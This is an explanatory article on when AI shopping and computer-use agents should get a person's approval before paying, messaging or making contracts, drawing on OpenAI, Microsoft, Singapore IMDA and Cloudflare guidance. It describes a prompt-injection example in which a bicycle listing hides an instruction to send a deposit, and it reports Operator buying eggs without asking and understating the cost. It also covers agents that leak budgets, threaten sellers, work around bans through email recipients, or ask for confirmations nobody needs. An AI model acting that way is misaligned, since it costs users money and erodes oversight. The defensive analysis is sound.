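# Human approval before AI agents buy, pay or negotiate for a user

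## The stages of a deal and the kinds of approval

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, sending messages or paying, to reach a goal that a person has set. A chatbot can recommend a bicycle, while an agent can also write to the seller, negotiate the price and pay. Human approval is a person's consent to such an action, given just before the agent takes it or in advance within set limits. Developers and payment companies have written rules on when an agent must have that consent, and these rules matter more as agents take over more of a purchase.

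In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described early shopping agents that search, compare and start simple actions with the user's confirmation. It thought it plausible that later agents would watch prices or contract terms over time and act within set bounds. Agents in Anthropic's office experiment, *Project Deal* (2026), have already gone further. Running on the company's Claude models, they bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without a person approving any of them. Anthropic said in a footnote that it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

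Besides the seller, three parties are involved in such a purchase. The user is the person the agent acts for. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the company that runs the product built on that model, including its screens, connections to shops and payment methods. These terms follow *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. One company can be both developer and deployer. A developer can train the model to stop and ask for approval, a deployer can write code that blocks a payment until the user presses a button, and a user can set a stricter limit than either requires.

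### A used bicycle for at most $400

Suppose a user tells an agent to find a used road bicycle in the right size and buy it for at most $400. A private seller across town has advertised a suitable one at $420. The seller would accept $280 but has told nobody.

A buyer's reservation price is the most they would pay, here $400, and a seller's is the least they would accept, here $280. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide the $120 difference. At $300 the user gets $100 of it and the seller gets $20, while at $390 the user gets $10 and the seller gets $110.

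A reservation price depends on the party's alternatives. If a nearby shop had an equally good bicycle for $330, the user would have no reason to pay this seller more than that, whatever limit the user had given the agent. The example assumes there is no such bicycle, so the user's limit and reservation price are both $400. In a real purchase the two can differ, and then a price within the limit can still be a bad one.

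The deal runs through nine stages.

| Stage | In the example | Paid so far | Can the user take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent reads listings and picks the $420 bicycle | $0 | Nothing to take back |
| First message | The agent asks whether the bicycle is still for sale | $0 | No, but little harm done |
| Offer | The agent proposes $250 | $0 | Usually, until the seller accepts |
| Counteroffer | The seller asks for $360 | $0 | The agent can simply refuse |
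| Disclosure of the budget | The agent writes that the user can go up to $400 | $0 | No |
| Ultimatum or threat | The agent writes that $300 is its last price, or that the seller will suffer for refusing | $0 | Only by losing face, and a threat may already have done harm |
| Acceptance | The two sides agree on $300 | $0 | Perhaps not |
| Payment | The agent sends $300 | $300 | Depends on the payment method |
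| Delivery | The user collects the bicycle | $300 | Only if the seller agrees to a return |

Real deals skip stages, repeat them and change their order. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike, before anyone had named a price. Another agent then asked $75 for an old folding bicycle in need of repair, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled at $65. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) guarded against this kind of disclosure when they had language models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. They gave each buyer agent a budget and told it not to reveal the figure unless necessary. Suppose a seller is asking $420 for a bicycle, would accept $280, and learns that the buyer can pay $400. The seller can come down to $400 and stop there, so the disclosure can cost the user as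 much as $120 before any payment is made.

A bargaining move is anything a party says or does to influence the terms of a deal before the two sides agree on it. Offers, counteroffers, disclosures, ultimatums and threats are all bargaining moves. An ultimatum is a final offer, such as "$300 or no deal." A threat is a statement that the speaker will harm the other party's interests unless that party complies. The two can sound alike, but only a threat would leave a party who refuses worse off than if the speaker had never got in touch. Suppose an agent tells a seller what it will do if the seller refuses its offer for a bicycle. Saying it will buy a different bicycle is an ultimatum, because the seller still has the bicycle and can wait for another buyer. Saying it will report the listing as stolen goods is a threat, because the report would harm the seller.

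Money leaves the user's account only at the eighth of the nine stages. By then the two sides have settled the price, and the user may also have a contract. Under *Automated transactions; contracts*, a section of Massachusetts law, an electronic agent and a person can form a contract by interacting. Two electronic agents can form one even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, offers national legislatures a 2024 model law with a similar rule, that a contract does not lose its validity solely because no natural person reviewed the steps that formed it. Neither rule prevents all other objections, such as that the agent went beyond what the user had allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* points out that courts have yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Still, a user who first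 hears of the bicycle when the app asks permission to send $300 may already owe the money. In practice few private sellers would sue over a used bicycle, though one of them may have turned away another buyer in the meantime.

### What approval is for

The most obvious reason to require a person's approval is that agents make mistakes. One participant in Project Deal ended up buying the exact snowboard he already owned. His agent knew little about him, since the interviews in which participants described their wishes lasted less than ten minutes, and he would probably have noticed the duplicate if he had been asked. The bargaining errors that Zhu and colleagues counted include paying more than the user's budget and settling too early, at a price within the budget that a more patient buyer would have beaten. Approval catches the first error more easily than the second. The user can see that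 $450 for the bicycle is over the limit, but a request to pay $390 looks fine because the user can't see that the seller would have gone down to $280.

Approval also guards against outsiders who take control of the agent. An agent reads web pages, emails and messages written by strangers, who can plant instructions in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or agent hijacking. The bicycle listing might contain a line, in type too faint for a person to notice, telling any AI assistant to send a $50 deposit to some other account first. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), analyses a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but the models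 differed sharply in how often they failed, so the choice of model matters. A confirmation step helps because an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads still can't confirm the payment for the user, but it works only if the screen shows where the money is really going. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* tells users that the company often designs agents to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, and advises them to check the details each time.

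When a cardholder disputes a charge, the merchant may have to show that the cardholder authorised it. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine ask how a merchant can do that when software started the payment, and they apply the distinction in agency law between express and implied authority. A user who orders two concert tickets for a named show at up to $400 each has given express authority, and anyone can compare the purchase with the instruction. A user who says to place the regular grocery order every Sunday has given implied authority to fill in the details, and a later dispute will be about what "regular" meant. A record of the user's approval, whether a logged click or one of the digitally signed mandates that payment companies now propose, leaves less to dispute.

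Finally, approval helps to settle who is responsible for the result. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) starts from the rule that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. Responsibility is less clear between a user and the company whose shopping agent bought the wrong bicycle. A user who saw the bicycle's correct photograph, size and $300 price and approved the purchase has a weaker complaint than one who learned of it from a bank statement.

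These purposes do not always call for the same design. If the user presses a button without reading the prompt, the approval still produces a record and shifts some responsibility onto the user, but it does not catch mistakes or stop attackers. A company that worries mainly about disputes may therefore accept a prompt that does little to protect the user.

### Four kinds of rule

The most direct rule is that the user approves each action. The agent shows one proposed step, such as "Pay $300 to this seller", and waits for a yes or no. This pause is called a confirmation prompt. The time and attention it takes from the user depend on how many actions need approval. If the agent must ask only before paying, the user answers once. If it must ask before every message, one bicycle could take 30 prompts when the seller is stubborn, since Zhu and colleagues let their agents bargain for up to 30 rounds.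 People who face many such requests tend to start approving them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. The seller may also find another buyer while the agent waits for a sleeping user to answer.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, aims to limit these requests. IMDA considers continuous oversight of agents impractical at scale. It recommends checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read literally, the second example covers every message the agent sends to the bicycle seller, so the user would be back to 30 prompts. IMDA also suggests that a system should refuse an action by default when the human supervisor cannot be reached, which protects the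 user's money but may lose them the bicycle.

Under a standing authorisation, the user approves in advance any action within stated limits, such as buying a used road bicycle in a given size for at most $400 before Sunday. The agent can then close a deal in minutes. Users can also combine this rule with prompts, and IMDA gives the example of a user who wants to approve only purchases above a certain amount. The weakness of a standing authorisation is that its limits may omit things that matter to the user. The bicycle instruction does not mention worn brakes, a cracked frame or a seller who cannot prove ownership, and it does not forbid the agent to reveal the $400 limit or threaten the seller. Under the price ceiling, $300 and $400 are equally acceptable, although the user would much prefer to pay $300.

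With review afterwards, the agent acts first, keeps a log, and gives the user a period in which to undo what it did. This takes the least of the user's attention, and it suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as saving a listing or making a bicycle reservation that the buyer may cancel for free. It suits the rest of the example badly, because a private seller may refuse a return and nobody can make a seller forget a number. Undoing an action can also burden the other party. A merchant can lose money when a cardholder successfully disputes a payment, and a seller whose buyer cancels has to start looking again.

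The last kind of rule is outright prohibition, under which the agent may not take an action even if the user would approve it. Prohibition requires no one's attention and doesn't depend on the user's judgement in a hurried moment. It also removes every legitimate use of the action, so forbidding all payments reduces a buying agent to a search tool. IMDA advises deployers to remove or restrict the tool itself, especially for higher-risk actions, rather than rely on instructing the agent not to use it. That works for paying, because an agent without access to a payment method cannot pay. It works less well for threatening, because the agent sends threats and polite offers through the same messaging tool. To block threats but allow offers, a deployer needs something that can judge what a message means, and such judgements are sometimes wrong.

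Products can combine all of these. One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a software-writing agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It reads files without asking but asks before editing them, and approval to edit lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be a standing authorisation that is permanent for a project, but the agent must ask again before running a suspicious variant of the command. Rules for external tools allow their use, deny it or require the agent to ask first. A bicycle-buying agent built on the same pattern might search freely, bargain within limits, ask before paying and be barred from threatening anyone.

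## Which actions developers say need a person's approval

In its settings for CodeBuddy, Tencent divides actions among the four kinds of rule. Most written guidance divides them by how much harm an action could do and how easily somebody could undo it. OpenAI has published such guidance since 2023, so its documents show how the rules changed as agents went from thought experiments to products that can make payments.

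### What the 2023 white paper proposed

Shavit and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of the danger. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, the deployer or the user could have prevented this, and the airline could have done so by requiring a human's consent to the purchase.

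They say a person should approve decisions that are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of getting them wrong, such as starting a large, irreversible payment. For less important actions, they suggest a ledger of what the agent has done that the user can read later. They add that actions reviewed only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. They would bar agents entirely from some actions, such as controlling weapons.

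They also proposed a trigger that doesn't depend on the particular action. A deployer can make an agent "time out" at intervals until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to go on. This guards against an agent running for much longer than anyone intended. Suppose the bicycle agent is still writing to sellers three weeks after the user lost interest. No single message would look wrong, but a weekly time-out would end the search.

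Shavit and colleagues worried that approval would become a "rubber stamp" if users lacked the context to understand what they were approving, or had too many decisions to spend much time on each. One remedy they suggested is a minimum review time before a user can approve an expensive action. They also noted that an agent allowed to send email but barred from some other action could get around the ban by persuading the email's recipient to take that action.

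They left open how the need for approval should depend on a model's measured reliability at a task, and whether some interactions, "such as formation of legal contracts", should always require the user's approval. Both questions matter especially for buying and bargaining.

### How Operator sorted tasks and actions

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, explains how OpenAI based its rules on severity and reversibility.

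OpenAI's staff separated tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps the model takes towards them. Buying a pair of shoes is a task, while searching for shoes, going to the retailer's checkout page and completing the purchase are actions. The staff then sorted both by the possible harm to the user or to others and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, because buying the wrong shoes would inconvenience the user. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Operator was to refuse entire tasks that the staff judged too risky, such as buying or selling shares, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions.

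On the bicycle task, Operator could have searched and opened listings without asking, but it would have asked the user before completing a purchase through a website's checkout. If the seller had wanted a bank transfer, Operator would have declined to make one.

OpenAI also tested the model without these safeguards on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the company considered reversible within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases of wrongly removing labels from many emails at once, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

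Reversibility is an imperfect criterion because users can undo a mistake only if they notice it in time. The wrong date in the reminder takes seconds to correct, but a user who relies on the reminder may not notice the error until after missing a dose. The cheesecake buyer's plane ticket had the same problem, since it was refundable only for a while.

The model received the rule partly through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before any user request. OpenAI did not publish Operator's system prompt, but the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced parts of it in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. The prompt instructed the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, deletion, appointment, message or file move. It also instructed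 the model not to ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps.

Asking for approval once, at the checkout, makes sense for an ordinary online shop. The user can easily undo everything before that by emptying the cart, and the checkout page shows the item, price and delivery address together, so one question there can catch errors from any earlier step. A negotiation has no such page. A counteroffer to the bicycle seller is a message, so the instruction requires the model to ask the user first, but it is also an intermediate step toward a purchase, so the instruction forbids asking. The model would have to choose between the two readings.

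Severity and reversibility do not explain every refusal either. The same system prompt told Operator to refuse tasks related to alcohol, cigarettes, gambling and song lyrics. Buying a bottle of wine puts no more of a user's money at risk than buying a pair of shoes, and it is no harder to reverse than a food order. Willison guesses that lyrics were on the list because the music industry is quick to sue, and age limits may explain some of the others. The company may therefore have Operator refuse some tasks, rather than ask for approval, because they create legal risks that a user's approval would do little to reduce.

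### The guidance in 2026

OpenAI now offers other companies tools to build agents of this kind. *Computer use*, its guide for these companies, generally advises them to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and to pause just before an action that would create a risk in the outside world. In mid-2026 the guide sorted risky actions into three levels.

At the strictest level, the agent must hand over to the user to perform the action. OpenAI put only two kinds of action there, the final step of changing a password and getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's warning about an insecure site. At the middle level, the agent must always ask immediately before acting. Actions at this level include confirming financial transactions, deleting data, changing who has access to an account, installing newly downloaded software, taking medical-care actions, and "sending, posting, submitting,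 or otherwise representing the user to a third party". At the lowest level, permission in the user's original request is enough, and the agent asks only if that permission is missing or unclear. This level includes logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading files and passing an age check.

Some of these rules are looser than Operator's. Operator left CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, to the user, while an agent built on the 2026 guide may solve one after asking. Operator had to ask before moving files, which now needs only the user's permission at the start. Operator refused to make banking transactions, while the guide requires an agent at most to ask first. The comparison is inexact because Operator was OpenAI's own consumer product and the guide is for other companies' agents.

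OpenAI tells developers to treat a clear instruction typed by the user, such as "buy any road bicycle in my size for up to $400", as valid. The agent must still ask for approval before paying, because financial transactions are not among the actions a user can approve at the start. As written, the guide therefore rules out a standing authorisation to pay.

OpenAI also says that an agent's request for approval should explain the action and its risk. One request may cover several well-defined actions that are about to happen, but not later steps that are still unclear. Before giving out sensitive data, such as contact details or precise location, the agent should name the data, the recipient and the reason. Typing such data into a form counts as sending it, because a website can record what a visitor types before the form is submitted. If the bicycle seller offers delivery, the agent should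 ask before it enters the user's address, unless the user has already agreed to that specific use.

Only the user's own words count as permission. If a listing contains "the buyer has already approved a deposit", the agent should not treat that as approval. If the text looks like an attack, the agent should stop and tell the user. The rule also covers emails and documents the user passes to the agent, because a stranger may have written them.

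By late November 2026 OpenAI had moved the detailed levels out of its main guide. In that guide, it now tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and anything else that is hard to reverse. It advises developers to enforce this in their own software as well as in the model's instructions, and to limit the number of steps, the time or the cost of a run. These limits serve some of the purpose of the white paper's time-outs, but a time-out brings in a person who can let the work continue, whereas a cost limit may end it.

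In such documents, "confirm" can mean a check by software rather than by a person. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, an agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and a few lines of code confirm each step by checking that the agent is typing the name Mira into the right box or pressing the right button. Nobody looks at a screen. That is a reasonable design for a badge, but a company could build a shopping agent the same way and truthfully report that every purchase was confirmed. The user approves purchases only if the deployer connects the confirmation function to a button that a person must press.

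Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate other programs on a user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use* page for Codex, the agent asks before it uses an app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to stop further requests for that app and can later withdraw that choice. Because approval applies to the whole app, it takes little of the user's attention, but it doesn't depend on how severe or reversible an action is. Permission to use a mail program covers both reading an old message and sending a new one, unless another rule separates them.

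Microsoft describes the actions that need approval in broader terms. Its *Application card* for Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and posts messages for office workers, says that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval. Microsoft says the same about its agent Scout, which can also fill in web forms. Scout sorts computer commands into those it approves automatically, those it asks about and those it denies. "Sensitive" could mean severe, irreversible or confidential, so a user could not predict from the word alone whether a first email to a bicycle seller would bring up an approval prompt.

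Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, as it stood in July 2025, requires appropriate human oversight when applications that customers build on its AI services make decisions or take actions that may have a consequential impact on a person's legal or financial position. The requirement depends only on how severe the impact may be, so it applies even if someone can reverse the outcome. "Appropriate" oversight could be approval of each action or something lighter.

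In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code for the models it develops, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and opened it to public consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of very powerful AI and should guide model development from 2027. The draft covers how models behave, while most of the guidance above covers how products are designed. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This bears on the loophole Shavit and colleagues described. Under the draft, an agent that cannot get approval to pay a deposit should lose the bicycle rather than email the user's brother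 to ask him to pay.

Among public bodies, Singapore's IMDA gives the most direct advice, recommending checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions. This is broader than the white paper's core case because it also covers small payments that nobody can recover. The CMA's rule that businesses are responsible for illegal conduct by their agents gives them a reason to want approvals, but it does not name any action that needs one.

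| Guidance | What triggers approval | Examples | Who can remove the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Operator (2025) | The final step of a task with outside effects | Purchases, messages, deletions, appointments | OpenAI, which wrote the system prompt |
| OpenAI, guide for developers (mid-2026) | An action that would create a risk in the outside world | Financial transactions, messages to third parties, deletions, new software | The deployer, who adapts the wording; the user, for low-level actions such as uploads |
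| OpenAI, Codex | Use of an app on the user's computer | Any app the user has not already allowed | The user, through "Always allow" |
| Microsoft, Scout | A sensitive action, or a command in the "prompt" group | Some commands run on the user's computer | Commands in the "auto-approve" group need no prompt |
| Microsoft, rules for customers (July 2025) | A possible consequential impact on a person's legal or financial position | Automated decisions and actions | Microsoft; the customer has to comply |
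| IMDA (2026) | A high-stakes or irreversible action | Payments, communications | The deployer, since the framework only makes recommendations |

The last column matters as much as the triggers, because OpenAI's strictest rules for developers are text that a company can rewrite before releasing its product. OpenAI says developers should adapt the wording.

### A purchase, an email and a contract

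The white paper's core case was a large, irreversible payment. Later lists dropped both conditions, so a $4 inner tube and a $300 bicycle require the same prompt. This rule is simple to apply, and the agent doesn't have to find out whether a payment is reversible, which depends on the seller's returns policy and the payment method. But people who buy many small things have to approve each one. IMDA's example reduces this burden by having the user approve only purchases above a set amount.

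Neither severity nor reversibility accounts for how often the agent gets a purchase wrong, which is the point of the white paper's question about reliability. A rough calculation combines the three. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed purchase is a mistake, *q* the chance that the user would spot the mistake in the prompt, and *L* the loss that remains after the user has reversed whatever they can. On average, asking saves the user

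*p* × *q* × *L*,

and it is worth asking when this exceeds the cost of the interruption. Suppose the agent picks an unsuitable bicycle one time in 20 and the user would catch half of those mistakes. If a private seller refuses returns and the bicycle is useless to the user, the loss is $300 and asking saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $300 = $7.50, which is worth a minute of most people's time. If a shop takes the bicycle back and the user loses only $12 in postage, asking saves 30 cents.

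By this reasoning, deployers could drop some approval prompts as models improve and *p* falls. But a company measures *p* on ordinary tasks, while an attacker who plants instructions in a listing will aim for payments that are large and hard to recover. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which OpenAI counted as part of severity when it sorted Operator's actions.

Email is harder to classify. Nobody can reliably recall a message once the other person has read it, so if reversibility were the only test, every email would need approval. But the possible harm depends on what the email says. Asking "Is the bicycle still for sale?" risks almost nothing, while sending the user's bank details could let someone empty the account. OpenAI's middle level covers every message to a third party, whatever it says. Under that rule, or a literal reading of IMDA's advice, the agent would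 have to ask the user before each counteroffer.

A shop might offer the user a bicycle on subscription at $35 a month for at least 12 months, with the first payment due in 30 days. Accepting the contract would commit the user to at least $420, more than their $400 limit, but no money would move until the first payment. A rule triggered only by payments would produce its first approval prompt a month later, for $35, when the user may already owe the rest. A rule based on severity, measured by the full commitment, would flag the contract before the agent accepted it. Reversibility is harder to judge at that point because it depends on the cancellation terms and the applicable law, and the user may learn whether they can cancel only when they try.

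It can also be hard to tell when an agreement is made. A subscription form usually ends with a button that is plainly the final step, but a message as casual as "OK, $300, see you on Saturday" may form a contract with a private seller. Under Operator's instruction, either the message or the payment could count as the final step. If the model took it to be the payment, it would ask the user for approval only after agreeing to buy.

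OpenAI's mid-2026 lists do not name contracts, so they contain no express answer to the white paper's question. But they cover most ways of making a contract, because accepting terms normally means submitting a form or sending a message on the user's behalf. The user would therefore see a prompt, and OpenAI's advice that prompts explain the risk suggests that it should mention the commitment. A deployer could still comply with the letter of the rule by asking only "Send this message?", without mentioning that the user would be bound. Microsoft's rule for customers covers contracts because they affect a person's legal position, but it lets the customer choose the form of oversight.

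## How browser and computer-use agents stop and ask

A rule that an agent must ask before paying works only if the agent stops before it pays. An agent that uses a web browser or a whole computer runs in a loop, which waits for a person only if someone has built in a pause. In each cycle, the model receives a screenshot and picks an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a word. Ordinary software then carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot.

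Suppose the $300 bicycle is on a marketplace site with an online checkout. The agent has put it in the cart and filled in the delivery form, and its next click will place the order.

### From the risky click to the user's answer

The agent first has to recognise that a click needs the user's approval. A screenshot doesn't always show this, because a button marked "Continue" may open a summary page on one site and charge the card on another.

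If the model detects the risk, it outputs a message to the user instead of a click, and the loop stops because there is no action to carry out. OpenAI published two such messages from Operator. In one, Operator had drafted an email requesting a password reset and asked whether to send it. In the other, it had selected the emails under one Gmail label, said it was about to delete them and asked whether to continue. Both messages came when only the last click remained, so the user could check the draft or the selection in Operator's browser window. The second message named the label but didn't give the number of emails.

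The model that chose the action also writes the description, so a single misreading can make both wrong. OpenAI found that Operator almost always copied long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, by reading them off the screen, and that it made mistakes when it did. If an agent misreads a seller's account number, its request for approval will probably show the wrong number too. The user would notice only by comparing it with the seller's own message.

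How long the agent then waits depends on what it asked. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a profile of the OpenAI product that replaced Operator, the agent needs the user's input to check out a shopping cart. In some other cases it asks for feedback and carries on if none comes. So if a user ignores a question about the bicycle's colour, the agent could choose one itself.

The page may change between the user's approval and the agent's click. One of OpenAI's sample programs therefore checks a button's position again just before clicking it. A shopping agent needs a similar check on the price, because a user's approval to pay $300 does not cover a price of $340.

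OpenAI tells developers not to carry out the action if the user says no, and to tell the model which steps ran and which did not before it continues. Without that information, the model might continue as if it had ordered the bicycle and start arranging the delivery.

### Pauses the model has learned

OpenAI trained Operator on examples of when to ask and when to refuse, so its confirmation prompts were largely learned behavior. A model trained this way can ask for confirmation on a website that nobody at OpenAI has looked at, but if it fails to ask, the software carries out the click.

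OpenAI measures confirmation recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asked. In January 2025 it tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action and found an average recall of 92%. Confirmations were the main protection against mistakes like the 13 the model had made without safeguards. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

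OpenAI did not say how it worked out the 90%, and the figure looks generous. A prompt prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user then spots the mistake. If the agent is as likely to ask about a mistaken action as about a correct one, the share of risk that prompts remove is the recall multiplied by the chance that the user spots a mistake in a prompt. With a recall of 92%, a 90% reduction requires the user to catch about 98% of the mistakes in prompts. If the user catches half of them, the reduction is 46%.

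Misses also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent reaches ten steps that need approval and has a 92% chance of asking at each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it asks at all ten is 0.92^10, or about 43%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 57%.

Real misses are probably not independent, because a model that overlooks one kind of action is likely to overlook it again. In the extreme case, the model asks at either all ten steps or none. The chance of a missed prompt is then only 8%, but when that happens, the user gets no prompts at all. The average number of missed prompts is 0.8 whether or not misses are independent.

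A missed prompt does no harm if the action was correct. If one step in 20 is a mistake, the miss rate is 8%, and mistakes are unrelated to misses, the chance that a given step is a mistake made without a prompt is 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one is about 4%. It may be higher, since a model that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand what it needs to ask about.

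In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on its o3 reasoning model. On the same test, recall rose to 94%, and the new model asked before every financial transaction in the set. In July the company released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with tools for research and running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% overall and 100.0% for financial transactions.

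| Model | Overall recall as first published | Overall recall as given in July 2025 | Recall on financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, first version (January 2025) | 92% | 90.8% | Not published |
| Operator, o3 version (May 2025) | 94% | 92.1% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, meaning the test recorded a missed confirmation when the agent had behaved correctly. OpenAI did not publish the exact fraction, but if it were half, the true recall would be about 95.5%. Both Operator models scored lower in July than when OpenAI first tested them, which suggests that the company had changed the test or its scoring. Differences of a point or two between the models therefore mean little.

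The perfect scores on financial transactions are the most relevant to buying, but OpenAI did not publish how many transactions it tested, so it is unclear how strong this evidence is. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, Operator was tested on about 30 transactions. A model that fails to ask for approval one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of asking all 30 times. The July test was probably larger, because ChatGPT agent scored 99.9% on high-stakes communications, a score that is only possible with several hundred trials or more.

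None of these scores measures unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100%, but its users would soon stop reading the prompts. OpenAI has since begun to look at this problem, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviours it checked for before releasing the model.

ChatGPT agent and Operator were supposed to refuse some requests even if the user approved them. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of test requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts, compared with 92% and 98% for the two Operator models. It would therefore usually, but not always, have refused to pay the bicycle seller by bank transfer.

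### The eggs that Operator bought without asking

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the reporter Geoffrey Fowler describes a test in which Operator skipped an approval prompt. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered and gave it his address. He also logged in to grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards, so that it could search.

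Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to the cart to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 plus $18.24 in fees and tip, a total of $31.43.

Operator bought something when the user had asked only for a search, and it also didn't ask before paying. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun to tighten the requirements. A case like this could still happen even with 92% recall and the improvements that followed.

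After the purchase, Operator reported a total of $19.68, which was too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If Operator had asked for approval, it might well have quoted the same wrong price. Fowler learned the true amount from his card company, which didn't rely on Operator's reading of the page.

### Watch mode and taking over the browser

Fowler's purchase went through while he was away from the screen. On some sites, Operator would have stopped because of watch mode, which lets the agent work only while the user is watching. OpenAI applied it to sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused and showed a warning with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". ChatGPT agent had a similar mode when it was released. Once its browser entered a sensitive context, such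 as a logged-in bank or email account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task.

Watch mode only needs the product to detect the kind of site and notice when the user has left, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising each risky click. But it ensures only that the user is present, and they may not be following what happens on the screen. It also uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save. Tasks usually take 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*.

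OpenAI also had a separate model check each screen for signs of prompt injection and pause Operator if it found any. In a test on 77 attempted attacks, the monitor missed one, which did not work on Operator anyway. It also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Over a 50-screen task, that rate gives roughly a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption.

When a site requires a login, ChatGPT agent pauses and asks the user to take over the browser. According to OpenAI, the product captures no screenshots while the user is in control, so the agent doesn't see the password. After the user gives control back, the agent tries to continue from where it stopped, but sometimes it has to start again or ask the user a second time.

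Taking over to log in protects the password but does little to limit what the agent does next. When Fowler typed in his own logins, he gave Operator the use of the cards saved in those accounts. ChatGPT agent's browser also keeps cookies between sessions, as an ordinary browser does, so if a user logged in to a shop last week, the agent may be able to enter the account today without asking. OpenAI advises users to log out of sites and clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

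### Pauses enforced by code

A developer can also put the pause outside the model. Many agents act through tool calls, in which the model writes a tool's name and the details to use, such as "pay" with the seller's account and $300. Ordinary software then runs the tool. An approval gate is code that holds the call until a person approves it. The gate still holds the payment if the model fails to ask, misinterprets the user's request or follows an attacker's instructions.

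*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other businesses, describes how to pause for approval when an agent writes a short program that calls several tools. The developer marks certain tools as needing approval. When the program reaches a marked tool, the software records the tool and the details of the call, then stops before making it. If the user approves, the software runs the program again from the start, reusing the recorded results of calls that had already finished. This prevents the agent from booking a van a second time when the user approves payment for a bicycle, for example. The software then makes the approved call and continues.

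Cloudflare's software can store a task paused for approval for months without keeping the agent running, but developers usually want a limit. In one of Cloudflare's samples, an expense claim fails if nobody approves it within seven days. Another sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. A private seller with other interested buyers would not wait that long, so an agent buying a bicycle would need a limit of minutes or hours.

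OpenAI also advises developers to enforce approval in their own software, and explains how to do so for agents that use computers. If the model requests several clicks at once, the software should stop before the first one that needs approval. Models that write programs to control the screen make this harder, since one program can contain many actions. In OpenAI's sample code, a person has to type "yes" before each program runs. OpenAI describes this as a cautious demonstration and says a real product has to apply rules to the individual actions inside the program.

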